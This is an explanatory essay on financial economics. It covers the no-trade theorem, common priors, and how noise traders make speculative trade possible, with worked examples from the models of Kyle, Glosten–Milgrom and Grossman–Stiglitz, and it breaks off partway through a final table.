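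Theorists usually say that agents have a common prior if their posteriors could all have come from a single prior. In *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Morris (2020) states that, under this definition, risk-neutral agents with finitely many signals have a common prior if and only if no feasible trade is acceptable to all of them. A trade is acceptable if everyone expects at least to break even after every signal they might receive, and someone expects to gain after at least one. Sebenius and Geanakoplos showed in 1983 that a common prior rules out such trades. Morris proved the converse in a 1991 thesis, and Feinberg later discovered it independently. Nau and McCardle had implicitly established the equivalence in 1990 while studying a different question.

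Samet later gave a geometric proof. Any weighted average of the posteriors an agent might hold could have been that agent's prior, so each agent has a set of possible priors. Two agents have a common prior if their sets overlap. If the sets do not overlap, some bet has a positive average payoff under every prior in agent 1's set and a negative one under every prior in agent 2's. Whatever signals they receive, agent 1 will accept this bet and agent 2 will take the other side. If the sets overlap, no such bet exists, because its average payoff under a shared prior would have to be both positive and negative.

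This is consistent with Milgrom and Stokey's weaker premise that people with different priors, such as the optimist and the sceptic, have already made their bets.

### Are different priors rational?

People with different priors can lose money as a group. Suppose a dealer sells an optimist a 65-cent ticket that pays a dollar if a drug works, and sells a sceptic a 55-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it fails. Each buyer thinks their ticket is worth 5 cents more than it costs. The dealer collects $1.20 and pays out a dollar whether or not the drug works, so the buyers together lose 20 cents to the dealer.

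Economists would call one person who bought both tickets at those prices irrational, because that person would be certain to lose money. But the optimist and the sceptic each have consistent beliefs, and neither is certain to lose. Hellman and Pintér conclude that ruling out such "money pumps" is enough to define a prior for one person, but that with several people there is more than one reasonable definition of a common prior, and the modeller has to choose.

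Harsanyi defended a common prior by arguing that only different information can justify different beliefs. Morris raises a practical reason for assuming one, the worry that a model with unrestricted priors could explain anything, but argues that a common prior is a substantive assumption that does not follow from economists' usual idea of rationality. Gul objected in 1998 that if there was never a time before people had private information, it is meaningless to say that their beliefs differ only because their information does.

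In *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, Samet (1996) gave a test for a common prior that requires no such earlier time. The test uses a chain that starts with agent 2's probability for an event, followed by agent 1's expectation of that probability, then agent 2's expectation of agent 1's expectation, and so on. In Aumann's four-state example, agent 2's probability of *A* is 1/3 or 1, depending on the state. Agent 1's expectation of it is 1/3 or 2/3, and agent 2's expectation of that is 4/9 or 2/3. The chain approaches 1/2 in every state, and a chain that begins with agent 1 does too. Samet proved that agents have a common prior exactly when, for each quantity, all such chains converge to the same value. This answers Gul's charge of meaninglessness, but the test would be hard to use. Morris cites a result by Lipman that a common prior has no implications for any finite number of steps in the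 chain, so asking traders a finite list of questions would not reveal whether they had one.

*No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors* (Gizatulina and Hellman, 2019) proves that common knowledge of rationality rules out speculative trade even when priors differ. Since Morris's equivalence is also a theorem, the two results must use different definitions of rationality or acceptable trade. The narrower definition of rationality is more useful for separating noise from other motives. Unlike noise traders, agents 1 and 2 at *x* = 3 update correctly and draw the right inference from each other's acceptance, even if one of them has a poor prior.

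### Securities whose value someone can verify

Traders with different priors do not always openly disagree about value. If everyone knows that one trader always learns exactly what a security is worth, nobody else will want to take the other side. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, weakens this requirement to threshold verifiability. A security is threshold verifiable if, for some number, there is an agent who would know in one state in the relevant group of the meet that the value is below the number, and in another state in that group that it is above. The agent need not know which side of the number the value is on in every state, or in the true one.

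Galanis proves that if a security is threshold verifiable, agents cannot have common knowledge that their expected values for it differ, whatever their priors. The agent's expected value must be below the threshold in one state and above it in the other, so it varies within the meet and cannot be common knowledge. If a security is not threshold verifiable and pays a different amount in each state, some set of priors makes such a disagreement common knowledge.

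Agents may trade a security even when their combined information tells them exactly what it is worth. One of Galanis's examples amounts to two coins, with each agent seeing one. The security pays a dollar if the coins match and costs its owner a dollar if they differ. Agent 1 thinks the probability of a match is one third, and agent 2 thinks it is two thirds. However the coins land, agent 1 values the security at minus 33 cents and agent 2 values it at plus 33 cents. Both know this, and they will trade.

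The theorem applies when the agents' valuations are common knowledge, which is a stricter condition than their willingness to trade being common knowledge. Suppose a share may be worth $0, $4, $5 or $9. Agent 1 learns whether it is worth more than $4.50, so agent 1 is threshold verifiable, and is nearly certain that the higher of the two remaining values is correct. Agent 2 learns nothing and is nearly certain that the share is worthless. In every state, agent 1 will buy at $2 and agent 2 will sell at that price. Their willingness to trade is therefore common knowledge, even though agent 1's exact valuation is not.

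The protection a threshold gives can also disappear as people talk. Galanis adds a fifth state to the two-coin example, in which the security pays $5 and agent 1 knows it. At first there is no commonly known disagreement. Once agent 1 announces any value other than $5, everyone rules out the fifth state, which leaves the original example.

*On the impossibility of insider trade in rational expectations equilibria* (2013) shows that when an insider knows an asset's true value, there can be no speculative trade in a rational expectations equilibrium, even without a common prior. Galanis suggests that catastrophe bonds, which lose their principal if a specified disaster happens, can be sold only because everyone knows that no scientist can predict the disaster with certainty.

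### Insurance and incomplete markets

An efficient allocation soon becomes inefficient as circumstances change, such as when the farmer buys another field or the retired couple's roof starts to leak. Some people never reach an efficient allocation because nobody sells a contract for the risk they want to insure. *Information-based trade* (Bond and Eraslan, 2006) cites Dow and Gorton's 1995 model, in which some people can trade only a subset of the assets. It also cites Grundy and McNichols's 1989 model, which has several rounds of trading and in which both efficiency and concordance can fail between rounds. In *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005), gains from trade come from different attitudes to risk.

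Private information can still prevent much of this trade. Suppose the Milgrom–Stokey bet also provides insurance worth 5 cents to each agent, because agent 1 owns a business that does badly when θ = 1 and agent 2 owns one that does badly when θ = 2. Before the signals arrive, they would always make the bet. Afterward, they make it only at *x* = 3, which happens 10% of the time. The insurance makes them prefer to bet there, where they would otherwise be indifferent. At *x* = 2, agent 1 would lose 50 cents on average to get 5 cents' worth of insurance, and agent 2 has the same problem at *x* = 4.

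In a model by Morris, informed traders profit by hiding among people who need to trade for other reasons. Suppose a share is normally worth $50. The buyer values it at a dollar more and the seller at a dollar less, so both gain from a sale at $50. Occasionally the share is worth $40 and only the seller knows, or it is worth $60 and only the buyer knows.

Suppose an uninformed buyer is offered a share for $50 and sees a 5% risk that it is bad. The buyer has a 95% chance of gaining $1 and a 5% chance of losing $9, for an average gain of 50 cents. The buyer therefore accepts, and an informed seller gets $50 for a $40 share. If the risk is above 10%, the buyer expects to lose money and refuses, which also prevents sales that would have benefited both sides.

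The buyer must also expect uninformed sellers to trade. Informed sellers with bad news always want to sell, so if uninformed sellers stay away, the buyer gets only bad shares. At a 5% risk, the buyer must believe an uninformed seller is at least 47% likely to trade. Sellers need the same confidence in buyers, and each side must be confident enough that the other is confident. Morris thinks the loss of this confidence helps explain why markets for asset-backed securities shut down in the autumn of 2008, including those for securities with no obvious losses.

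### Assets whose value depends on their owner

In Milgrom and Stokey's model, θ determines what an asset pays, whoever owns it. But someone who buys a controlling stake in a company also decides how to run it, and may learn something useful from the seller's willingness to sell.

Bond and Eraslan give an example with two equally likely states, α and β. The company is worth 2 if the owner takes action A in state α, 1 if the owner takes B in state β, and nothing otherwise. The buyer and the seller are equally capable of running it. Each receives a private signal, *a* or *b*, that identifies the state correctly with probability 3/4. The buyer offers 0.8 after either signal, and the seller accepts only after seeing *b*.

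- **The seller.** After *a*, the seller would choose A and expect 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, so the seller keeps the company. After *b*, the seller would choose B and expect 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, so the seller accepts 0.8.
- **The buyer.** Acceptance reveals that the seller saw *b*. If the buyer saw *a*, the two signals cancel out, and the buyer chooses A and expects 1/2 × 2 = 1. If the buyer saw *b*, state β is 90% likely, and the buyer chooses B and expects 0.9.

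Both sides gain from the sale of the company, even after accounting for everything the trade reveals, because the buyer also gets the seller's information and makes better decisions with two signals than with one. Neither side is trading for insurance or making a mistake.

Bond and Eraslan's main examples are large stakes in troubled companies and distressed debt, where the new owner must make a decision. By contrast, someone who buys a hundred shares in a large company has no say in how it is run. The paper extends the argument to investors who decide only how to divide their portfolio, but the gain is easiest to see in the corporate case.

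### Trading to learn one's own skill

In *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem*, Lubensky and Smith (2014) suppose that people trade partly to find out whether they are good at it. In their main example, half of all newcomers are skilled and receive perfect signals about one part of an asset's value. The rest receive pure noise. Nobody knows which type they are, and each person can trade for two periods. After a trade, both sides learn the asset's value and can compare it with their signals. Those whose signals looked right trade again, and the others stop.

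Skilled traders are 50% of newcomers but 83/160, or about 52%, of everyone willing to trade, because more of the unskilled have stopped. A newcomer therefore expects to lose slightly on the first trade, but can trade again with better prospects after a good result or quit after a bad one. The value of this choice exactly offsets the expected loss. If people could trade only once, none would. With repeated trading, about 18% of people trade in each period, even though all trade is zero-sum and everyone has a common prior.

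An observer who saw only one period would mistake the newcomers for noise traders because they knowingly make losing trades, but over a lifetime they break even on average. Lubensky and Smith also cite studies in which traders were more likely to quit after early losses.

The argument depends on trading being the only way to learn. Someone who could test their skill by recording predictions without betting would have no reason to accept the first loss. The argument is also fragile. Newcomers only just break even, so staying out is equally good for them, and the model has another equilibrium in which nobody trades. Any trading cost would make that the only equilibrium, because the gains add up to zero and leave nothing to cover it.

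Lubensky and Smith explain trade among rational agents by adding a few people who trade to hedge or raise cash. Speculators then have a strict incentive to enter, because they can capture some of the gains from trading with these people. A few hedgers may attract many speculators, so high trading volume does not by itself show that hedging needs are large. But if speculators have a common prior and trading is costly, they can cover their costs only with what they gain from the hedgers.

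### Whether hedging needs are large enough

Several economists judge that needs such as hedging and raising cash are too small to explain the volume of trade, though none of them measures those needs directly. Bond and Eraslan call it implausible that risk-sharing drives all trade, because people's needs would have to change as quickly as trading volume does. Odean wrote in 1999 that trading volume was "perhaps higher than can be explained by models of rational markets". Lubensky and Smith, who quote this, add that the growth of automated high-frequency trading makes it even harder to attribute most transactions to hedging or a need for cash.

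Morris also thinks trading volume is too large to explain without differences in belief, and concludes that models of financial markets should drop the common prior. Morris would use psychology to explain where people's beliefs come from, while still assuming that people learn from each other's willingness to trade. Bond and Eraslan note that most financial economists have instead added noise traders to their models.

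## What a noise trader is and why random orders bring trade back

A noise trader is a trader whose orders do not depend on information about the asset's value. Noise traders can have many motives, and their orders can be predictable. If a pension plan buys $200 of the same share for an employee on the first of every month, everyone can predict the order. It is still noise, because the plan would place the order regardless of what anyone had learned about the company.

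### Chance, cash and false signals

Economists use the term for three kinds of behaviour that have little in common.

Some noise traders exist only in models and trade at random. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) draws their total order from a normal distribution with mean zero, independently of the asset's value. These traders have no preferences or budget, and their orders don't depend on the price.

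Other people trade because they need cash or have some to invest. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, call them liquidity traders and mention promotions, unemployment, deaths and disabilities as possible reasons for their trades. In their model, each trader has a number ρ that measures how much they value future money relative to money today. Someone who expects a share to be worth $50 and has a ρ of 0.9 will sell it for anything above $45, while someone with the same expectation and a ρ of 1.1 will pay up to $55. These traders are rational and, unlike Kyle's noise traders, won't trade if the terms are bad enough. Milgrom had also co-written the no-trade theorem, which the 1985 paper cites. If ρ did not vary between people, the dealer would have to set buying and selling prices so far apart that nobody would trade.

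The third kind of noise trader acts on a false signal. Black (1986) writes in *Noise* that people sometimes "trade on noise as if it were information". They may have heard a rumour, or read an accurate report that is already reflected in the price, and they wrongly expect to profit from it.

Part of the mistake may be a bad argument about odds. Treynor's *The Only Game in Town* (1995, reprinted from 1971) describes investors who reason that picking shares at random is as likely to make money as to lose it, so trading on any information at all must do better than break even. They overlook the spread between buying and selling prices that the market maker, a dealer, has to charge to survive. According to the summary in *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022), the market maker generally loses to people with real information, but it gains from people who only think they have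 it and from people who trade for ordinary investment purposes.

### From random supply to random people

Economic theorists used noise in their models before they introduced noise traders. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) traces noise to a problem Sanford Grossman raised in 1976: nobody will pay for information if prices already reveal it. Grossman solved this by making something else about the market uncertain, such as the total stock of the asset.

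Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), built a model in which uninformed traders see an asset's price but not its supply, which varies at random. When the price is high, they cannot tell whether informed traders have good news or the asset is merely scarce. Prices therefore reveal only part of what informed traders know, so those traders can recover the cost of their information.

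Dow and Gorton point out that it was unclear what the random supply represented in reality, since the number of shares in a company does not usually vary from day to day. But if a company has 100 shares and noise traders decide to hold 10, everyone else has to hold the other 90, so the noise traders' random demand looks like random supply to everyone else. *Listening to the Noise in Financial Markets*, a 2023 paper, describes this as a common interpretation.

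Kyle's model explicitly includes noise traders, along with a single insider who knows what the asset is worth and market makers who see only the total of all orders. He describes the noise traders as providing "camouflage" for the insider, who makes money at their expense. Kyle told Dow and Gorton that he had not invented the term "noise trading" and thought it came from Grossman. It was in use by February 1982, when it appeared in a draft by Black and Stone (1982), *Futures Markets and Public Policy*.

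Modellers still use much the same device. In *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* (2026), several insiders trade over many rounds, and the noise traders' order in each round is a random draw from outside the model. This makes the mathematics manageable but leaves unexplained why anyone would trade that way. Dow and Gorton also find it odd that noise traders in these models are as likely to buy as to sell, since it is easier to think of emergencies that force people to sell than to buy.

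### Black's case for noise

Black had worried about the absence of trade well before Milgrom and Stokey proved their theorem. In *Liquidity Premiums* (Black 1970), he argued that people who need cash can draw on savings deposits or Treasury bills instead of selling risky securities. All trading in individual risky securities would then be based on information. Traders with worse information would lose to traders with better information and drop out. The least informed of the remaining traders would then do the same, and so on until nobody was left. Prices would still respond to news, but through "potential trading rather than actual trading".

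This is an informal argument about people who learn from their losses, so it is closer to Fudenberg and Levine's result than to Milgrom and Stokey's. Its obvious problem is that people do trade individual securities. By 1982 Black had an explanation. He and Stone, who worked at the US futures regulator, wrote that the volume of trading could be explained only by assuming many noise traders, whom they called "fools or gamblers". Their noise traders choose positions in the same way as informed traders, except that they use a random number instead of comparing the asset's expected payoff with its price. Black and Stone left liquidity trading out of the model because they thought there was too little of it to matter.

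In *Noise*, Black reasoned, much as Milgrom and Stokey had, that people with information about a company would be wary of trading with each other. He added that without trading in individual shares there would be no practical way to price mutual funds or index futures, so he thought the whole structure of financial markets depended on noise traders.

Black rejected the explanation that Morris prefers, that people start from different priors, because he thought that differences in belief "must derive ultimately from differences in information", which is Harsanyi's position. He also rejected cash needs as an explanation, for the same reason as in 1970. His remaining explanation was that some people trade even though they would be better off not trading, either because they mistake noise for information or because they enjoy trading.

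The argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the case against each alternative. Black offered little evidence on how much people trade for cash, and he admitted that he could not think of a conventional empirical test that would distinguish his views from other people's. He also thought traders could not always tell whether they were trading on information or noise, because someone with good information can never be sure that the price does not already reflect it. If it does, trading on that information is no better than trading on noise.

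### Which premises fail

The person on the other side of a trade comes from the small fraction of investors who have a reason to trade, and that reason may be information. This is why an acceptance from a rational agent is bad news for whoever made the offer. Treynor (1981), in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?*, observed that people naturally think of the other trader as a random draw from all investors.

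An acceptance from a random agent carries no information, because the agent would have accepted anyway. If agent 1 cannot tell whether the other agent is random, an acceptance is still bad news, but less so than before.

The three kinds of noise trader undo the theorem in different ways:

| Noise trader | Why they accept | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trades at random | No reason | Premise 5: they may accept a trade that they should expect to lose by. Premise 6 fails with it. |
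| Needs cash | The trade meets the need | Premise 2: the starting allocation is no longer efficient. |
| Acts on a false signal | They expect to profit | Premise 4: they misjudge their own information. If they simply hold a different view of what the signal means, premise 3 fails instead. |

The first step of the proof assumes that everyone expects to do at least as well by trading as by staying out. A random trader can violate this assumption by trading at an expected loss. Someone else can then expect to gain from trading.

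When the retired couple sell shares to fix their roof, everyone may benefit, and this may even be common knowledge. Gamblers who enjoy trading also benefit, in a way that Milgrom and Stokey's utility functions leave out. But the buyer of the couple's shares doesn't know about the roof, so their order looks much like a coin toss. A modeller who cares only about prices can therefore replace the couple with a random number. This is a poor substitute in a study of who is better or worse off, because a random trader gets no benefit comparable to the couple's repaired roof.

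A model with noise traders drops one of the theorem's premises, so trade in that model does not refute the theorem.

Breugem (2026) argues in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* that theorists don't need noise traders. Most models with informative prices assume constant absolute risk aversion, under which a person takes the same dollar risks whether rich or poor. Breugem proves that only preferences of this kind make prices reveal everything traders know. With other preferences, prices reveal only part of it, and information is worth paying for even if nobody trades at random.

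This would remove one reason for adding noise, which is to keep prices from revealing too much. It does not avoid the no-trade theorem, which holds for any risk-averse utility function. Breugem also reports positive trading volume, but a change in preferences cannot produce trade on its own if the starting allocation is efficient and the theorem's other premises hold. The trade must have another source, such as a starting allocation that people would have wanted to change anyway.

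### The Milgrom–Stokey bet with random agents

To calculate how random agents affect the Milgrom–Stokey bet, suppose that each side is a random agent with probability ε and rational otherwise. A random agent accepts the bet after any signal. Everyone knows ε, but nobody knows which kind of agent they are facing.

Suppose rational agent 1 has learned that *x* is 3 or 4, and rational agent 2 accepts only after learning that *x* is 2 or 3.

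- At *x* = 3, which has a prior probability of 0.10, agent 2 always accepts. The bet is fair, so agent 1 gains nothing on average.
- At *x* = 4, which has a prior probability of 0.20, only a random agent 2 accepts. Agent 1 wins 75% of these bets and gains 50 cents on average.

Agent 1's expected gain per accepted bet is therefore

(0.20 × ε × 0.50) / (0.10 + 0.20 × ε) = ε / (1 + 2ε).

This is positive for every ε above zero. If 1% of agents are random, it is about 1 cent. At 10% it is 8.3 cents, and at 100% it is 33 cents, which is what a naive agent expects to gain. The naive agent's reasoning would be correct if everyone else accepted at random.

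Now suppose that each accepted bet costs the agent *c*, which could be a fee or, loosely, the compensation that a slightly risk-averse agent wants for taking the risk. Agent 1 gains from accepting if ε / (1 + 2ε) is greater than *c*, or

ε > *c* / (1 − 2*c*).

With a cost of 5 cents, ε has to be above about 5.6%.

That threshold assumes that a rational agent 2 always accepts after "2 or 3". Below it, rational agents still trade, but they no longer accept every time they get a strong signal. If only 2% of agents were random and rational agents always accepted after their strong signals, each would gain about 2 cents per bet and pay 5, so they would want to stop. But if they all stopped, anyone who accepted would be facing a random agent, and agent 1 would gain 33 cents per bet after learning "3 or 4", so agent 1 would want to accept again. In equilibrium, rational agents accept about 35% of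 the time after their strong signals, and their average gain exactly covers the cost.

Trading on the weaker signal, that *x* is 1 or 2, is worthwhile for agent 1 only with far more noise. A rational agent 2 refuses at *x* = 1, where agent 1 would gain 60 cents on average, and accepts at *x* = 2, where agent 1 loses 50. Weighting these by their probabilities gives agent 1 an expected gain of 0.15ε − 0.10, which is positive only if ε is above 2/3. Even with no costs, agent 1 should refuse unless most agents are random.

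### Who pays for the gains

The bet only moves money from one side to the other, so any gain for the rational agents has to come from the random ones. Leaving out costs, and assuming that rational agents accept only after their strong signals, the averages for each pairing are:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | The bet goes ahead at | Share of meetings | Agent 1's average gain per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
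| Rational | Rational | *x* = 3 | 10% | 0 |
| Rational | Random | *x* = 3, 4 | 30% | 10 cents |
| Random | Rational | *x* = 2, 3 | 30% | −10 cents |
| Random | Random | every signal | 100% | 0 |

If 10% of agents are random, a random agent loses an average of 9 cents per meeting and a rational agent gains 1 cent. There are nine rational agents for every random one, so total gains equal total losses. The last row is the situation Treynor's investors have in mind, but random betting breaks even only against other people who bet at random.

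At that level of noise, 14.5% of meetings lead to a bet, whereas slightly risk-averse agents would never bet if they knew everyone was rational. More than half of these bets (8.1 of the 14.5 percentage points) are between two rational agents. They gain nothing from each other on average, and each accepts only because the other might be random. So the total volume of trade can be much larger than the volume involving noise traders, as in Lubensky and Smith's model, where a few hedgers attract many speculators.

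### When everyone can see who is random

In this version of the bet, nobody can tell who is random. Suppose instead that every random agent wears a badge.

The no-trade theorem now applies again when two agents without badges meet, so they refuse the bet if they are even slightly risk-averse. A rational agent 1 who meets a random agent 2 can ignore agent 2's acceptance and rely on the private signal alone. Agent 1 gains 33 cents per bet after learning "3 or 4" and 11 cents after "1 or 2", and refuses only at *x* = 5. The bet goes ahead in 75% of these meetings, up from 30%, and the random agent loses an average of 15 cents per meeting, up from 10.

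Trade therefore occurs whether or not the random agents are known, because premise 5 fails either way and somebody will take the other side of a bad bet. The badges do stop rational agents from betting with each other. With 10% random agents, the share of meetings that produce a bet happens to stay at 14.5%, but every bet now involves a random agent.

The badge hurts random agents because the stakes are fixed and they have only one person to deal with. In a market, it could help them. People with no private information could compete to fill an order they knew was random, which would push the price toward a fair one. *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* studies liquidity traders who announce the size of their orders in advance, which shows that the orders aren't based on private information. The announcement typically lowers their trading costs, but it can help or hurt other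 traders.

Competition may not remove all of the loss. If some bidders for an announced order are informed, the others risk winning the order only when the informed bidders do not want it. An informed trader would also like to pass off an order as random, so the announcement works only if bidders have a reason to believe it.

If the market makers in Kyle's model could identify the noise traders' orders, they could subtract them from the total and see exactly what the insider was buying. They would work out the asset's value from the insider's order and charge the full value, which would leave the insider with no profit.

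## How noise changes prices and profits

Introducing noise traders resolves the two questions that Milgrom and Stokey left open. Informed traders can profit at noise traders' expense, which gives people a reason to gather information, and informed traders' orders carry that information into prices. How much they earn, and how much information they reveal by trading, depends on how the market sets prices.

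### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Nobody pays for research if the share price already reveals the results. But if nobody does any research, the price reveals nothing, and someone could profit from research that is cheap enough. Grossman and Stiglitz therefore concluded that a competitive market whose prices reveal everything has no equilibrium.

The random supply of shares in their model restores an equilibrium. A share pays *g* + *h*. Anyone can learn *g* by paying a cost *c*, and nobody can learn *h* in advance. All traders have the same constant absolute risk aversion, *a*. Leaving out interest, an informed trader wants (*g* − *P*) / (*a*σ*h*²) shares at price *P*, where σ*h*² is the variance of *h*. If a fraction *s* of traders are informed and there are *x* shares per person, supply equals demand when

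*s* × (*g* − *P*) / (*a*σ*h*²) + (1 − *s*) × (an uninformed trader's demand at *P*) = *x*.

Uninformed traders see *P* and know how much they themselves demand at that price. They can therefore rearrange the equation to find

*w* = *g* − (*a*σ*h*² / *s*) × *x*,

but they cannot separate *g* from *x*. The price gives them a noisy measurement of *g*, which becomes more accurate as more traders pay for research, because *s* divides the noise.

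People pay for research until it is no better than watching the price. Grossman and Stiglitz show that this happens when

(variance of the payoff given the price) / (variance of the payoff given *g*) = exp(2*ac*).

Suppose that *g* and *h* each have a variance of 1 and that exp(2*ac*) is 1.1. An informed trader faces a variance of 1, so an uninformed trader must face 1.1. The extra 0.1 is the part of *g*'s variance that the price leaves unexplained, so the price reveals the other 90%.

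This condition does not depend on the amount of noise. If the standard deviation of supply doubles, twice as many people pay for research, and if it falls to a tenth, so does the number of informed traders. In both cases the price still reveals 90%, as long as some traders remain uninformed.

With no noise, there is no equilibrium value of *s*. If even a few traders were informed, everyone could infer *g* exactly from the price, so each informed trader would do better not to pay for research. If no one were informed, everyone would face a variance of 2, far above 1.1, and research would be worth buying. With very little noise, an equilibrium exists and the price is highly informative. Grossman and Stiglitz expected trading to be thin in that case, because nearly everyone is uninformed and holds the same beliefs.

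### The dealer's spread

Everyone in that model trades at a single price. A dealer instead sells at one price, the ask, and buys at a lower one, the bid. Glosten and Milgrom showed that adverse selection is enough to create this gap, even if the dealer is risk-neutral, has no costs and makes no profit on average.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $0 or $1, with equal probability. Traders arrive one at a time, and each can buy or sell one share. A fraction π of them know the value, so they buy if it is $1 and sell if it is $0. The rest are noise traders, who buy or sell with equal probability.

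If the share is worth $1, the next trader buys with probability π + (1 − π)/2, which equals (1 + π)/2. If it is worth $0, only noise traders buy, and the probability is (1 − π)/2. By Bayes' rule, an order to buy therefore raises the probability that the share is worth $1 from one half to (1 + π)/2. A dealer who asked for more than this would lose the customer to a rival, and one who asked for less would lose money. The same reasoning applies to an order to sell, so

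ask = (1 + π)/2 and bid = (1 − π)/2.

The dealer does not regret a sale, because the ask already equals what the dealer will think the share is worth after selling it.

If 20% of traders are informed, the ask is 60 cents and the bid is 40 cents. An informed trader who buys pays 60 cents for a share worth a dollar and gains 40 cents. A noise trader who buys pays 60 cents for a share worth 50 cents on average and loses 10 cents. Sales work the same way. Out of 100 traders, 20 gain 40 cents each and 80 lose 10 cents each, so $8 moves from noise traders to informed traders and the dealer breaks even.

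| Informed share π | Bid | Ask | Informed trader's gain | Noise trader's average loss | Transfer per 100 traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $0.10 | $8.00 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $12.50 |
| 80% | $0.10 | $0.90 | $0.10 | $0.40 | $8.00 |
| 100% | $0 | $1 | $0 | – | $0 |

The transfer is largest when half of the traders are informed. When all of them are informed, a share worth a dollar sells for a dollar, so no profitable trade remains, as the no-trade theorem implies.

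The same method prices the Milgrom–Stokey bet. Suppose a dealer trades a claim that pays a dollar if θ = 1, that 20% of traders have agent 1's information, and that the rest are noise traders. The dealer breaks even with an ask of 52.7 cents and a bid of 46.7. An informed trader buys after learning "3 or 4", when the claim is worth 66.7 cents, or "1 or 2", when it is worth 55.6, and sells after learning "5". Informed traders gain 12.1 cents each on average, and noise traders lose 3.0. Once more than about 45% of traders are informed, the ask rises above 55.6 cents, and buying after "1 or 2" is no longer profitable. In the bet with fixed stakes, agent 1 could profit from that signal only if more than two-thirds of agents were random.

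### How trading moves the dealer's quotes

Each order changes what the dealer believes. With 20% informed traders, a buy order multiplies the odds that the share is worth $1 by 1.5, and a sell order divides them by 1.5. After one purchase at 60 cents, the dealer's next ask is about 69 cents and the next bid is 50 cents. If the share is worth $1, 60% of orders are to buy. After about 50 trades, purchases will typically outnumber sales by ten, which puts the probability of $1 at 98%. Noise slows this process but does not stop it. Glosten and Milgrom prove more generally that the dealer's and the traders' expectations converge, as long as both buying and selling remain reasonably likely.

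A spread that covers a dealer's costs makes recorded prices bounce between bid and ask, so a rise tends to follow a fall. A spread due only to adverse selection produces no such pattern, because each trade changes the dealer's estimate of the value. In principle, economists could use the amount of bounce to separate the two causes of the spread, but Glosten and Milgrom note that doing so would also require knowing how much public news arrives between trades.

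The noise traders in this version accept any price. In the original model they can refuse, and the market may then close. Suppose half of the noise traders want to invest and value the share at 60 cents, and the other half need cash and value it at 40. If 10% of traders are informed, the ask is 55 cents. A noise trader who buys at that price loses 5 cents on average, but gets a share they value at 60. At 20% informed, noise traders are only just willing to trade. At 21%, the ask would be 60.5 cents, so they stop buying. Anyone who still wants to buy must then be informed, so the dealer raises the ask to a dollar. The bid falls to zero for the same reason.

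Glosten and Milgrom compare the closing of a market to the "lemons" problem that George Akerlof described in 1970, in which sellers of bad used cars drive out sellers of good ones. They add that a closed market tends to stay closed, because the trades that would have revealed the insiders' information no longer happen. A dealer with some monopoly power could keep the market open by losing money on early trades and recovering it later, and in their example this would benefit everybody.

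### One insider and one auction

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders learn from the price but ignore the effect of their own orders on it. According to Dow and Gorton, Martin Hellwig called such traders "slightly schizophrenic" in 1980. Kyle's insider accounts for this effect when choosing how much to trade.

The asset's value *v* follows a normal distribution with mean *p*₀ and standard deviation σ*v*. The insider sees *v* and orders *x* shares, where a negative *x* is a sale. Noise traders order *u* shares in total, with mean zero and standard deviation σ*u*. Market makers see only the sum, *y* = *x* + *u*. Competition between them forces the price to equal their best estimate of *v* given *y*.

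Suppose the market makers use a linear rule, *p* = *p*₀ + λ*y*, where λ is the price change caused by an order for one share. Noise orders average zero, so an insider who orders *x* shares expects a profit of

(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*) × *x*.

This is largest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀) / (2λ), so the insider trades β = 1/(2λ) shares for each dollar by which *v* differs from *p*₀.

The market makers' best estimate comes from a regression of *v* on *y*, which has the slope

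λ = βσ*v*² / (β²σ*v*² + σ*u*²).

Multiply both sides by β. The left side, λβ, must equal one half, so the insider's part of the variance of total orders, β²σ*v*², must equal the noise traders' part, σ*u*². This gives

β = σ*u* / σ*v* and λ = σ*v* / (2σ*u*).

Suppose that σ*v* is $10, σ*u* is 1,000 shares and *p*₀ is $50. Then β is 100 and λ is half a cent per share. If the asset is worth $60, the insider buys 1,000 shares, which raises the expected price to $55. The insider could buy more, but each extra share would raise the price paid for all of them. The expected profit is $5 a share, or $5,000 in total. Averaged over all values of *v*, the insider's profit is σ*v*σ*u*/2, which is also $5,000.

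The noise traders lose the same amount on average, λσ*u*², or $5,000, and the market makers break even. If the noise traders happen to buy 1,000 shares, the market makers cannot rule out that the insider is buying, so they raise the price by $5 even though the order carries no information about the shares' value.

Only net orders move the price. If some noise traders buy 5,000 shares and others sell 5,000, the price stays the same. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) concludes from this that net buying should predict short-term returns better than total volume does.

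Kyle proved that this is the only equilibrium with linear rules, and Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium*, proved that there are no others. Part of their proof limits what noise traders can lose. Suppose *v* and *u* are both measured in standard deviations, with *v* taken relative to its mean, and *M* is the market makers' estimate of *v*. The noise traders' average loss is then the average of *u* × *M*. Whatever the insider's strategy, 2*M* − *v* has a variance of 1, because the error in a best estimate is uncorrelated with the estimate. The covariance of 2*M* − *v* with *u* is twice the loss. Two variables with a variance of 1 cannot have a covariance above 1, so the loss is at most one half, or σ*v*σ*u*/2 in the original units. Monteiro and Tourky show that every equilibrium reaches this limit and that only Kyle's strategy does so in equilibrium.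 The $5,000 is therefore the most that noise traders could lose on average to any insider while prices are fair.

The result depends on the normal distributions. Monteiro and Tourky cite Cho and El Karoui, who found a strongly nonlinear price rule for an asset with only two possible values.

### As the noise shrinks

In Kyle's auction, the price reveals half of what the insider knows, however little noise there is. In the example, the variance of *v* is 100 before trading and 50 once people see the price.

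| Standard deviation of noise orders | Insider's order if *v* is $10 above *p*₀ | Order that moves the price by $1 | Insider's average profit | Variance of *v* that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | 1,000 shares | 200 shares | $5,000 | 50 |
| 100 shares | 100 shares | 20 shares | $500 | 50 |
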